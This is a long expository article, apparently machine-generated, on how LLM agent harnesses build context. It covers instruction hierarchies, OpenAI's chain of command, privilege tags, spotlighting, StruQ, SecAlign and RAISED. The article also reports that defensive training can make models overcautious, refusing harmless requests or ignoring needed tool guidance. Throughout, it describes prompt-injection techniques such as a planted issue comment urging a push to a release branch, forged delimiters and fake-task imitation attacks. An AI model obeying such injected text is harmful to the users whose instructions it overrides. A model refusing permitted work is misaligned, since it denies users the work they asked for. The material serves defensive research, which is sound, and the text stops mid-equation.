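# Context construction policies for LLM agents: which sources enter, in what order, and with what trust labels

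## What an agent's context contains and who writes it

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to choose actions, such as running a command, editing a file or opening a web page, and carries them out until it has finished a task. The model only turns text into more text, so anything it should take into account at a given step must be in the text it receives for that step, called its *context*. The software around the model, called the *harness*, assembles the context before every call from the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, files from disk and the results of earlier actions. A harness's *construction policy* is the set of rules by which it includes, orders, labels and drops text.

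Most users never see these rules, but the rules affect whether an agent follows their instructions. An agent may break its user's instruction because a stranger's text in the same context influenced the model more, or because the instruction is no longer in the context. A more capable model would not prevent the second failure, because it would not receive the instruction either.

### The agent loop

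Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a repository that other people wrote. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The harness assembles a context and sends it to the software that runs the model. This software converts the text into *tokens*, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary (typically a short word or a piece of a longer one). The model produces more tokens, which the software converts back into text. That text is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as running the test suite.

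The harness runs the tests, because the model does not execute anything itself. Google's developer guide *Function calling with the Gemini API* labels the step of executing the function "Your Responsibility". The harness then appends the log to the context and calls the model again with the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, an audit of twelve agents, write the loop as two lines:

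Tᵢ = M(Cᵢ; 𝒯)

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ exec(Tᵢ; E)

Here Cᵢ is the context at round *i*, M the model, 𝒯 the set of available tools, Tᵢ the tools the model selects, and E the environment (files, terminal, network) in which the harness executes them. The harness adds whatever tool output it keeps to the next context, regardless of who wrote it.

The context therefore only grows. Codex resends the entire conversation with each request, so the total data it sends over a session rises with the square of the session's length. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens for one call, including both the input and the model's answer. Bolin notes that an agent could exhaust the window by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

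### How messages become one sequence

A harness sends the model a list of messages, each with a *role*, a message type that indicates how much weight the content should have. OpenAI's guide to the harmony response format, which it used to train its open-weight gpt-oss models, lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. When instructions conflict, roles earlier in this list take precedence. This ranking is called an *instruction hierarchy*.

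The guide also shows how the whole conversation is converted into one sequence of numbered tokens, a step that hosted services hide from the user. Each message starts with reserved token 200006, followed by the name of the role, token 200008, the content, and token 200007, which ends the message. In one worked example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. Two messages come before the question: a system message with the date and the desired reasoning effort, and a developer message that asks for a friendly tone and defines three functions. The model adds a line of reasoning and a call to one of the functions. The application runs the function and writes a tool message with the result (sunny, 20 degrees), then opens a new assistant message and leaves it empty for the model to continue.

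Other providers cut the list up differently. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the Claude API has no special role for tools at all: the result of a tool call travels as a marked block inside a user message. Google's older interface likewise puts a function's response into a message with the role "user", while Google's *Migrating to the Interactions API* describes a newer one that gives the result a step of its own. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, compare four current formats:

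| Interface | Operator's instructions | User's text | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Chat Completions | system and developer messages | user message | tool message |
| OpenAI Responses | system and developer messages | user message | separate function-output item |
| Anthropic Messages | system instructions | ordinary content in a user message | tool-result block in a user message |
| Google Interactions | system instruction | user input | separate function-result item |

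He and colleagues reduce the columns to three levels, with instructions from the operator (whoever builds or deploys the agent) at the top, the user's text below them, and tool results at the bottom. They count Anthropic's tool-result block as tool level even though it arrives in a user message. That seems right, since the block's type still distinguishes it from what the user typed.

The application chooses a message's role, which need not match the author of the text. In its Model Spec of May 2024, OpenAI (2024) stated that the application always sets the role and the model never generates it. The "user" role was for what end users type, but also served as "a catch-all" for other data that the model should see. Codex still uses the role in a similar way. According to Bolin, it sends standing instructions collected from several places as one user message and a description of the working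 directory as another, then adds what the user typed. It therefore helps to distinguish the role from *provenance*, the record of where a piece of text came from and who could have written it.

### Instructions and data in the same channel

Databases have a similar problem, which programmers usually solve by sending the query and the user's input through separate channels, so that the database never executes the input. A language model receives both instructions and data through a single channel. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li et al., 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, attributes the vulnerability to prompt injection to this design, in which the model processes inputs with different levels of trust as one sequence, with no isolation of privileges between them.

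The markers around each message help because, as He and colleagues argue, a model could not otherwise tell the user's instruction from an attacker's. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and no code enforces the boundaries they mark. They work only because developers train models to weigh text by its role, and that training can leave a model trusting text too much or too little. Anthropic's newer interface, for example, lets an operator add a system message in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* warns that two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, can treat a genuine system message as untrusted text and ignore it when it comes straight after a tool result, because Anthropic trained them to resist instructions in tool results.

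Many harnesses also put their own tags around files, notes or tool descriptions. These tags are weaker still because, as Li and colleagues point out, they are ordinary text, not reserved tokens, so an outside author can type them too.

In *indirect prompt injection*, which exploits the shared channel, a third party plants instructions in content that an agent will read while working for someone else, and the model acts on them as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. The attacker needs no access to the application, only to something it is likely to retrieve. In direct injection, the malicious text is in the user's own input. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 concern indirect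 injection, including most of the work on agents.

### Who can write to each source

A *context source* is any place from which the harness takes text. The agent with the failing test has seven sources, which differ widely in who could have written their text.

- The vendor writes the built-in system prompt. Some harnesses, Codex among them, let the user replace part of it through a configuration file.
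- The vendor also writes the descriptions of the built-in tools. The user may have added others, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside services to agents. Whoever runs such a service writes its descriptions, and can change the list of tools during a conversation.
- The project instruction file, often AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds standing guidance that the harness loads without being asked. Anyone with write access to the repository can edit it. A stranger who proposes a change can supply a version too, which the agent may load when a maintainer opens the proposal on her own machine to review it.
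- Only the user writes the request. It reads: fix the failing test, and "do not push to the release branch".
- Anyone with an account on the hosting site can write a comment under a public issue. The agent reads one from a stranger who claims to know the cause of the failure.
- The test log looks like machine output, but its words come from the authors of the tests, of the code under test and of every library that prints something during the run.
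- The agent itself wrote the saved notes, in an earlier session. Any text in its context at that time may have shaped them, so their possible authors include everybody above.

Some harnesses load still more, such as file names and recent commit messages, and outsiders can write those as well.

The notes last longer than the comment. Li and colleagues describe each source as a triple (*s*, *ρ*, *σ*) of content, role and *scope*. Scope is how long and how widely the harness reloads the source, which can be for one session, one project, or all the user's projects. A comment that the agent fetches through a tool has session scope, so it disappears when the session ends. But if the agent copies a sentence from the comment into a project note, the harness reloads that sentence every time somebody starts the agent in the repository.

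Suppose the stranger's comment correctly diagnoses the bug, then tells agents to push the fix to the release branch. The harness cannot refuse all text from strangers, because the diagnosis is useful and the log, which strangers also contributed to, shows whether the fix worked. The user wants the agent to use the information in the comment and the log without following instructions in either.

### The four decisions of a construction policy

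*Inclusion* determines whether and when a text enters the context. The harness could load the whole issue thread at the start, or wait until the model requests it. Many agents take a middle course with skills, which are short files of guidance for a particular kind of work. The context holds each skill's name and a one-line description, and the full text enters only when the agent invokes the skill. Leaving a text out keeps any injected instructions in it away from the model, but also any information that could help fix the bug.

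Cost strongly influences the order of the context. Providers can reuse the computation from an earlier call only while the new context begins with exactly the same tokens. This reuse, called prompt caching, favours putting stable text first and changing text last. Codex requests therefore open with a system message, the tool definitions and the model's instructions, followed by the conversation. When the user changes the permissions midway, Codex appends a new developer message instead of editing the old one, because an edit near the top would invalidate the cache for everything after it. Order can also settle conflicts. Anthropic specifies that later system messages take precedence over earlier ones. This rule covers the operator's own instructions and does not establish how much position affects the weight a model gives to other text, such as a comment at the very end.

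A *trust label* records how far a text may direct the agent. It can be a role, a tag in the text, or metadata that the harness keeps outside the model. In the example, the request should carry a higher label than the comment. Anthropic tells developers to keep tool output, retrieved documents and web content out of system messages, because they would gain the operator's authority there. The same reasoning applies to a harness that pastes the stranger's comment into a user message, because the model then receives the comment under the role of the person it works for.

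The final question is *overflow*, or what to remove when the context window is nearly full. Codex compacts the conversation once the number of tokens passes a threshold, replacing the list of messages with a shorter one. In an early version, the user triggered this by hand, and the model wrote a summary that became the new starting point. Codex now does it automatically through a special OpenAI service, whose output includes an encrypted item that people cannot read. In the failing-test example, the user gave the rule about the release branch once, near the start, and thousands of lines of test log may have accumulated since. If the shorter list omits the rule, the agent may push to the release branch even with no attacker involved.

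### How researchers measure injection

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of test runs in which the agent does what the injected text asks. Task success (many papers call it utility) must be measured too, because an agent that ignores every tool result would have an attack success rate of zero but would never fix a test. AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), reports both. It measures task success with and without an attack, since an injection can disrupt the user's task even when the attacker's goal fails. The benchmark has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, a Slack workspace, travel booking and banking) and 629 security cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. Code checks the state of the simulated environment after each run, so no second model has to judge the transcript. For the coding agent, the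 equivalent checks would be whether the test now passes and whether a new commit has appeared on the release branch.

Scores of this kind depend heavily on the tasks. Wang and colleagues object that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full, so a defence can do well by suppressing whatever the agent reads along the way. Real work is often more like the failing test, where the agent needs the log to decide its next step. They built a benchmark of such tasks, AgentPI, and ran eight defences on it. None combined strong protection, explainable decisions, high task success and low delay, and some of those that restrict the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent. Scores also depend on the attacks. In 14 of the 37 attack papers in their survey, an algorithm searches for wording that works, yet most evaluations of defences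 still use fixed, hand-made templates, so a low attack success rate in those evaluations is weak evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who can keep trying.

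## OpenAI's instruction hierarchy: training models to weigh text by its role

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to weigh text by its role. Much of the later work on the problem builds on the paper or disputes it.

They compare the model to an operating system, which runs ordinary programs with few privileges and reserves full control of the machine for its core, the kernel. In a model without a hierarchy, they argue, every instruction runs as if it came from the kernel, so a sentence in a stranger's email has the same standing as the developer's rules. Their remedy ranks system messages first, user messages second, the model's own outputs third and tool outputs last. (In 2024 the system message came from the application's developer. OpenAI has since given developers a role of their own and kept system messages for itself.)

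The operating system analogy is limited because training only makes a model less likely to follow an instruction that it should ignore. An operating system blocks a forbidden operation every time, because the hardware enforces the boundary.

### How OpenAI made the training examples

Most lower-role instructions don't conflict with higher-role ones, and a model that ignored them all would be useless. Wallace and colleagues therefore call a lower-role instruction *aligned* if it fits the goals and rules of the higher-role ones, and *misaligned* if it does not. Suppose a developer sets up a bot to sell cars. A user's request for answers in Spanish is aligned. Telling the bot to become a gardening helper is misaligned, and so is asking it to explain the Navier–Stokes equations, because that request has nothing to do with selling cars. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can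 continue without following it, and otherwise refuse.

To create training data for aligned instructions, the researchers had a language model write requests with several parts, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split each one into pieces ("write a poem", "use Spanish", "use 20 lines"). They placed the pieces in messages with different roles and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

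For misaligned instructions, OpenAI trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-role text. For example, if a system message forbade legal advice and the user tried to trick the model into giving some, OpenAI trained it to give an answer that followed the rule, or to refuse if no useful answer was possible.

In some tasks, such as translating or summarising a text, no instruction within the text counts as aligned, because the model should process the text whatever it contains. For these tasks, the researchers added a system message that told the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They used GPT-4 to identify the answers in which the injection worked anyway, discarded them, and trained the model on the rest without the added message. This technique, called context distillation, trains a model to behave as if the prompt were present, so developers no longer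 need to include it.

Tool results received the strictest treatment: the researchers counted every instruction in them as misaligned. They took existing examples of web browsing and had a second model, trained by reinforcement learning to confuse the model under attack, write instructions into the search results. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the original answer, as if the inserted instructions were absent. Their definition of a misaligned instruction does not require this blanket rule, and Wallace and colleagues give a link labelled "Click here for the Philadelphia 76ers score" as an example of an aligned instruction for a browsing model. They accepted the rule for the first version and listed it as something to refine.

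### What the training changed

OpenAI compared the trained model with another copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned in the same way but without the hierarchy examples. The trained model resisted attacks better on every main test, with the largest gain, 63%, on attempts to extract the system message. Wallace and colleagues deliberately left some kinds of attack out of the training data: jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training), attempts to extract passwords, and injections through tools other than the browser. The model improved on all of these too, by up to 34%. The gain on unfamiliar tools matters most for agents, because nobody can train a model on every tool a user might connect.

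OpenAI also tested describing the hierarchy in the system message instead of training the model to follow it. This worked much less well, although adding such a message to the trained model sometimes improved its results further.

The training also made the model refuse some harmless requests. It followed non-conflicting instructions nearly as often as the comparison model on most tests, but did worse on innocent questions about the system message and on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Both tests target cases where this training was likely to cause problems, so Wallace and colleagues expected little effect in ordinary use. They also thought strong attacks would probably still work, and said they had yet to study whether such models could be robust enough for agents in high-stakes uses.

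### The Model Spec's chain of command

OpenAI now sets out the ranking in its Model Spec, the public document on how it wants its models to behave, under the name "chain of command". It revises the document often. In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes six levels:

| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Model Spec that no message can override |
| System | Further rules from OpenAI, and system messages |
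| Developer | Developer messages, and defaults that developers can change |
| User | User messages, and defaults that users can change |
| Guideline | Defaults that the situation alone can override, such as not swearing |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's own earlier messages, quoted text, attachments and images |

To decide what to do, the model should collect every instruction in the Model Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It should then drop any instruction that conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that looks like a mistake. It should exclude text without authority from this process and treat any instructions there as information about what somebody wrote.

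Text in quotation marks or a data format such as JSON has no authority by default, even inside a developer message. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text in such a format, a practice close to Microsoft's spotlighting. If a user pastes a web page without marking it as quoted, the model should work out where the pasted text probably begins and treat it as a quotation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article on productivity that ends with a request to search the user's email for private data. The model should summarise the article, mention the odd request and ask whether the user meant it.

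Anthropic ranks the parties less strictly. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users, but only roughly in that order. Operators cannot remove certain user protections, and they lose trust if they ask for something clearly harmful. The two companies largely agree on tool results and documents, since Claude too should treat instructions in them as information.

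### When a document may give instructions

A user often wants the agent to follow a document. OpenAI handles this through delegation, in which an instruction with authority gives some of it to text that has none. In one example, a developer's message quotes a customer's preferences and tells the model to follow them on style but ignore anything that affects substance. The customer wants each reply to end with a set phrase and wants any shipping discount he requests. The model should use the phrase but refuse the discount, because the developer delegated only style.

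Delegation can also be implicit. According to OpenAI, a user who asks a coding agent to build a feature normally expects it to follow the project's AGENTS.md and README files and relevant code comments, even if the agent reads them through a tool. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow low-risk instructions that the user clearly intended. It should ask the user before following an instruction that may be intended but could have serious side effects. In the remaining cases, it should act on its best guess and say so prominently in its answer.

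How much trust a file deserves depends on where it came from and how much the user is likely to know about its contents. OpenAI considers an AGENTS.md file in the working directory more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page not trustworthy at all. Even if a user explicitly asks the model to follow a security page on the company's wiki, the model should stop and ask if the page recommends switching off two-factor authentication, because an attacker may have changed the page since the user last looked at it.

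Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, turn the same idea into a security condition that every agent action must be traceable to an instruction from an authenticated user. When the user explicitly delegates trust to a document ("follow this recipe"), actions that come from it are authorised within the scope of the delegation. This is stricter than OpenAI's rule, because the paper's example requires the user to name the document. It is also easier to check, because under implicit delegation the model must guess what the user would have wanted, and an attacker can disguise an injected instruction as an ordinary part of the task.

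### How well models keep the hierarchy

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they do not yet always behave that way. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually writes the spec to be up to three months ahead of its current models. Training can also miss rare situations, or produce the right behaviour for reasons that do not carry over to new situations.

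Strong models score very well on simple conflicts between two levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports scores above 99% on tests such as resisting attempts to extract the system message. Models resist injection through tool results less consistently. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on AgentDojo without any added defence, and attacks succeeded in 39.5% of runs against Google's Gemma-4-12B, 11.7% against Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and 5.8% against Qwen3.8-27B. Nemotron's rate may be lower than Gemma's partly because Nemotron is less capable. It completed only 48.5% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 84.5% for Gemma, and a model that often fails at its user's task may also fail at the attacker's.

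### More levels than roles

Roles do not settle every conflict an agent can face. Zhang and colleagues point out that text under one role all has the same rank, even when its sources deserve very different amounts of trust. For example, an administrator and an ordinary member of a group chat both write user messages, and a research agent may receive a government report and an anonymous blog post through the same search tool. Since developers fix the roles when they train the model, a harness cannot simply add more.

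Zhang and colleagues propose to attach a *privilege value* to each instruction instead. The harness wraps the instruction in a pair of text tags that contain the value, and puts a rule for resolving conflicts at the start. With instructions I₁ to Iₙ, values v₁ to vₙ, a function f that adds the tags and a rule M, the model receives

x′ = M ∘ f(I₁, v₁) ∘ f(I₂, v₂) ∘ … ∘ f(Iₙ, vₙ)

where ∘ means that one text follows another. In the *ordinal* version the values are ranks, and privilege 1 overrides privilege 2. If two conflicting instructions have the same rank, the model should follow the later one, as under the Model Spec. In the *scalar* version the larger number wins, so a harness that has already used 40 and 61 can still insert a source at 50. The usual ranking of roles still comes first, and the tags only settle conflicts within a role. The scheme assumes that the harness or the developer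 sets the values, for instance from a file's location or a sender's verified position.

To test whether models can follow such values, the researchers built a benchmark of 853 tasks. In the 427 coding tasks, the model solves a short Python problem under 12 style instructions that fall into four groups of conflicting options. One group might ask for indentation with two spaces, four spaces and tabs, each at a different privilege. The code must pass its tests and obey the top-ranked instruction in every group. The other 426 tasks add conflicts at up to seven privilege levels to prompts from 46 real agents. None of the conflicts is disguised as an attack, and the researchers assigned the values at random so that a model could not succeed by guessing which source usually matters more.

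The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 33.2%. More levels made the tasks harder even when the number of instructions to obey stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model, between the version with 6 levels and no conflicts and the one with 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts. On the coding tasks, more reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 15.5% with reasoning off to 60.9% at high effort, where the gains levelled off.

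These scores make the models look worse than they are, because a task counts as passed only if the model gets everything right. A coding task has six winning instructions, so a model that obeyed each of them 90% of the time, independently, would pass only about 53% of such tasks. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with GPT-5's result of over 99% is also weaker than it seems, because that result comes from an earlier model on much simpler tests. The models they tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

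Irrelevant details of the tags affected the outcome, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the scheme. Switching from ranks to scalar values lowered GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks by 8.4 points and Opus 4.6's by 8.0 points, although the order of the instructions was the same. Changing each scalar value by at most three, again without altering the order, changed whether GPT-5.4 passed or failed in 16.4% of the tasks. The benchmark does not test the rule for ties, because conflicting instructions always have different values. It also does not cover attackers who write a high privilege into their own text, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A harness would have to remove any such tags from outside content before adding its own.

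### Instructions that the task needs

Even with a finer ranking of sources, an agent still needs a way to handle cases where the least trusted source contains an instruction it must follow to complete its task. For example, a website may tell a visitor to confirm a password change by entering the code sent to her inbox. An agent reads that instruction in a tool result, and it cannot change the password if it ignores every instruction in tool results.

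Dhouib and colleagues show that training against injection can cause this failure. In one example, a user asks for a password change and tells the agent to complete it without further help. The original model looks up the required code with its tools and finishes the task, but the model with defensive training stops and asks the user for the code. They found such failures after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers and after SecAlign++, a published defence that trains a model to prefer answers to the user's task over answers to an injected instruction. They argue that both kinds of training constantly push the model away from directions in tool results and give it little reason to follow the useful ones, so it can satisfy the training by acting on none of them.

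Their own method, RAISED, tries to keep the model's original behaviour and remove only the influence of the injection. A frozen copy of the model first invents small simulated environments, with tools written in Python, a user's request and a program that checks for success. Many of the requests can succeed only if the agent follows guidance in a tool result, such as a required next step or a way to recover from an error. The frozen copy solves the tasks, then writes injections for some of the tool results without seeing the user's request. A second copy, the student, trains on the solved tasks to minimise

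L(θ) = E Σᵢ D_KL(qᵢ ∥ p_θ(· | hᵢ′))

Here qᵢ is the frozen model's probability distribution over the next token at position i, given the clean text. The student, with parameters θ, predicts the same token from hᵢ′, which is the text up to that point, either clean or with the injections added. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions differ and is zero when they match. E is the average over the solved tasks. The student therefore learns to behave the same with and without the injections, while the useful guidance stays in the text in both cases.

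OpenAI's 2024 training on search results had a similar aim to RAISED, since it also used the original answer as the target. But RAISED matches the model's full range of predictions instead of a single answer, and it deliberately includes tasks that depend on guidance from tools.

AgentDyn is a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which outside content can contain both injections and instructions the agent has to follow. The results for Gemma below are percentages.

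| Test | No defence | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: task success, no attack | 84.5 | 77.3 | 83.5 |
| AgentDojo: task success under attack | 64.0 | 74.8 | 80.5 |
| AgentDojo: attack success rate | 39.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| AgentDyn: task success, no attack | 61.7 | 45.6 | 60.0 |
| AgentDyn: task success under attack | 55.5 | 46.2 | 55.5 |
| AgentDyn: attack success rate | 53.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

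Both defences stopped nearly all of the attacks, so they differ in how much useful work the model still completes. SecAlign++ lowered Gemma's success rate by 7 points on AgentDojo and 16 on AgentDyn, where tasks include following outside instructions. On five other benchmarks of tool use without attacks, the model with SecAlign++ mostly did as well as the undefended one or slightly better. This fits the explanation that the training makes a model less likely to follow guidance from tools but doesn't reduce its general skill at using them. The loss was smaller for Nemotron, whose success rate fell only from 25.0% to 22.2% on AgentDyn and did not fall on AgentDojo.

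Dhouib and colleagues also measured how far each kind of training moved Gemma's predictions on 500 ordinary questions unrelated to attacks. Fine-tuning on example answers moved them 44 times as far as RAISED's objective did, and preference training moved them 29 times as far. The researchers do not claim that this drift causes the loss of task success, but it shows that the older methods change much more than the behaviour they target.

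RAISED was tested only on static attacks, which are written without studying the defended model, so the rates near 1% may not hold against an attacker who adapts. The student also copies the original model's mistakes, including any tendency to trust a bad source when no injection is present. RAISED's developers recommend using it with access controls and sandboxes rather than in place of them.

### The comment in the repository

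In the failing-test example, the stranger's comment includes a request to push to the release branch, which the user has forbidden. Under the Model Spec, the comment has no authority because it arrives in a tool result. The agent should treat the comment's diagnosis as information, check it against the code and the test log, and not push to the release branch. It would also be helpful to tell the user about the request.

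The answer would be the same if the user had never mentioned the release branch. Pushing code there is hard to undo, the user did not ask for it, and she has no control over what strangers write under an issue. At most, the agent should ask her whether to push. A suggestion in the same comment to run the test with more detailed logging is different, because it serves the task and does little harm if it is useless. Refusing to act on it because it came from a stranger would be the fault that Dhouib and colleagues describe.

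If the user instead writes "follow the maintainer's steps in the issue", she delegates authority to one person's comments, so the agent needs to know who wrote each comment. A harness that strips the names to save space makes this impossible. One that keeps them could also add privilege values that rank the maintainer's comments above the stranger's, although the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that current models would not apply the ranking reliably. If the user has ruled out pushing to the release branch, the delegation does not permit it, even if the maintainer's steps include it.

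All of this depends on the harness giving the comment the right role. If the harness pastes it into a user message after the request, the two have equal rank, and the rule for ties gives priority to the stranger's text because it comes later. The only protection left is for the model to recognise the comment as pasted text.

The hierarchy also doesn't protect against a comment that contains no instruction. The stranger could falsely claim that the test fails because a security check is too strict, and the agent might weaken the check in good faith. Qu and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call judgment manipulation. They require an agent's decision to stay the same when someone adds material irrelevant to the correct answer, such as praise for a paper the agent is reviewing. A false diagnosis is harder to handle because it is relevant to the task, so the agent has to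 consider it. Rerunning the test may not expose the false diagnosis either, since the test could well pass once the check is weaker.

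## Microsoft's spotlighting: marking untrusted text inside the prompt

Developers who build on a hosted model usually cannot retrain it, but they can change how outside text appears to the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) named this approach spotlighting. The harness visibly transforms the untrusted text, and the system prompt describes the transformation and tells the model never to obey instructions in text marked this way.

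The paper describes three forms. Suppose the stranger's comment on the failing test includes the words "The test fails on Windows":

| Form | What the model receives | What the system prompt explains |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<The test fails on Windows>>` | The comment is the text between the two symbols |
| Datamarking | `The^test^fails^on^Windows` | A caret replaces every space in the comment |
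| Encoding | `VGhlIHRlc3QgZmFpbHMgb24gV2luZG93cw==` | The comment is in base64, a standard way to write data as plain characters, and the model should decode it |

Delimiting marks only the start and end of the comment. Datamarking puts a mark between all the words, so it also marks the request to push to the release branch, however far down the comment it appears. Encoding changes every character in the comment.

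### The original tests

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and on the older text-davinci-003. They generated 1,000 documents, each containing a variation of one simple attack that told the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer. If the model wrote a proper summary and mentioned the odd instruction, they counted the attack as a failure.

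With no defence, the attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo in roughly 50 to 60% of summarising tasks. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, while a warning with delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. In tasks that involved answering questions about a document, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them badly because the model made mistakes decoding the text, although GPT-4 performed well on most tasks. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding for the strongest models only, datamarking for the rest, and delimiting for none. They also noted that datamarking may not suit some kinds of text, such as code. This is a serious limitation for a coding agent because in Python, for example, the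 number of spaces at the start of a line is part of the program. Base64 avoids this problem but makes the text a third longer, which matters when a test log already fills much of the context window.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models are old, the attack was crude, and the tests did not involve an agent or tools. The sample prompts also put the document inside a system message, where Anthropic now tells developers never to put outside content.

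It is also unclear why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that the marks move the text into a different region of the model's internal representations. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers report that a version that inserted a marker into emails every eight characters worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected phrases, which made the model less likely to recognise them. If so, the marks protect the model more by making the instructions harder to read than by identifying the source of the text.

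Microsoft still uses spotlighting alongside other defenses. Microsoft (2025) lists it and hardened system prompts as preventive measures, with detection tools as a further layer. Microsoft has also added spotlighting to Prompt Shields, a product for developers.

### Forgeable tags and reserved tokens

Delimiters are weak because the stranger can type them too. If the harness ends the comment with two angle brackets, the stranger can put two angle brackets in the middle of it. Both pairs turn into the same tokens, so the model can't reliably tell which pair the harness wrote, and it may read the rest of the comment as text from outside the marked block. A longer or more elaborate tag has the same problem if it consists of ordinary text.

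Hines and colleagues assume that an attacker has read the whole system prompt, so they suggest choosing a new random marker before each call. A marker of *k* characters from a set of *N* has *N*ᵏ possible values, or about 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. They also suggest inserting markers at random points, so that text written without spaces is still marked. The harness can instead use a character that never occurs in normal text, and delete it from any incoming text. If the harness encodes the text, it needs an encoding that the attacker cannot prepare for. ROT13, which shifts each letter by 13 places, fails this test because applying it twice restores the original text, so the harness could turn a comment already written in ROT13 into a readable instruction.

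An attacker can't exactly copy a random marker, but a model may also accept an imitation. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama-7B, a small open-weight model, with text that imitated the application's format. The text contained a false answer to the user's task, followed by what looked like the start of a new task. This worked in 96% of cases against the undefended model, and in 85% when the researchers put ordinary delimiters around the data. The halving Microsoft measured depended on a much weaker attack.

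A reserved token solves the problem of exact copies. It has its own number in the model's vocabulary, like the tokens that separate messages in OpenAI's harmony format, and a correctly written harness produces that number only when it marks a boundary itself. If the stranger types the token's name, the harness can delete it or convert it into tokens for ordinary letters. This only works if the harness handles untrusted text separately from the markers. If it joins everything into one string before converting it to tokens, it could turn the stranger's text into a real boundary.

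StruQ's filter deletes the names of its reserved tokens from the data, repeating until nothing changes, because deleting one name can join the text on either side into another. It also removes double hash signs, because the model still sometimes treated them as the text delimiter that the reserved token had replaced. As a minor drawback, the filter would damage some harmless comments on code-hosting sites, where most comments are written in Markdown, which uses double hash signs for headings.

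### StruQ: fine-tuning on reserved tokens

A new reserved token means nothing to a model before training, so Chen and colleagues took models that had not yet learned to follow instructions and taught them to follow only those in the instruction part of the input. Half of the training examples were clean. In a quarter, they appended an unrelated instruction to the data, and in the last quarter they added a fake answer followed by a fake new task. In every example, they trained the model to answer the real instruction. OpenAI's later training on roles, described above, extends the same idea from two levels to four.

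The tests covered 208 tasks and more than a dozen kinds of attack. Hand-written attacks succeeded in at most 2% of cases against the defended versions of either Llama-7B or Mistral-7B. Imitation delimiters with a spelling mistake, a different case or a missing colon worked in 85 to 93% of cases against the undefended models and in none against the defended ones.

StruQ had little effect on answer quality. On AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older model, Llama's win rate was 67.2% without StruQ and 67.6% with it. Mistral's fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

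In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the filter and the training provided most of the protection, while the reserved tokens mainly preserved the quality of the answers. When they replaced the reserved tokens with text delimiters but kept the filter and the training, the strongest imitation attack still succeeded in only 1% of cases, and Llama's share of wins was 66.0%. All of the tests were single exchanges without tools, so they don't establish how well an agent would work after the same training.

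### SecAlign and the cost for agents

*SecAlign* (2024) trains the model on pairs of answers. For each input *x* with an injection, the pair consists of a good answer *y_w*, which responds to the user's instruction, and a bad answer *y_l*, which responds to the injected one. The training minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

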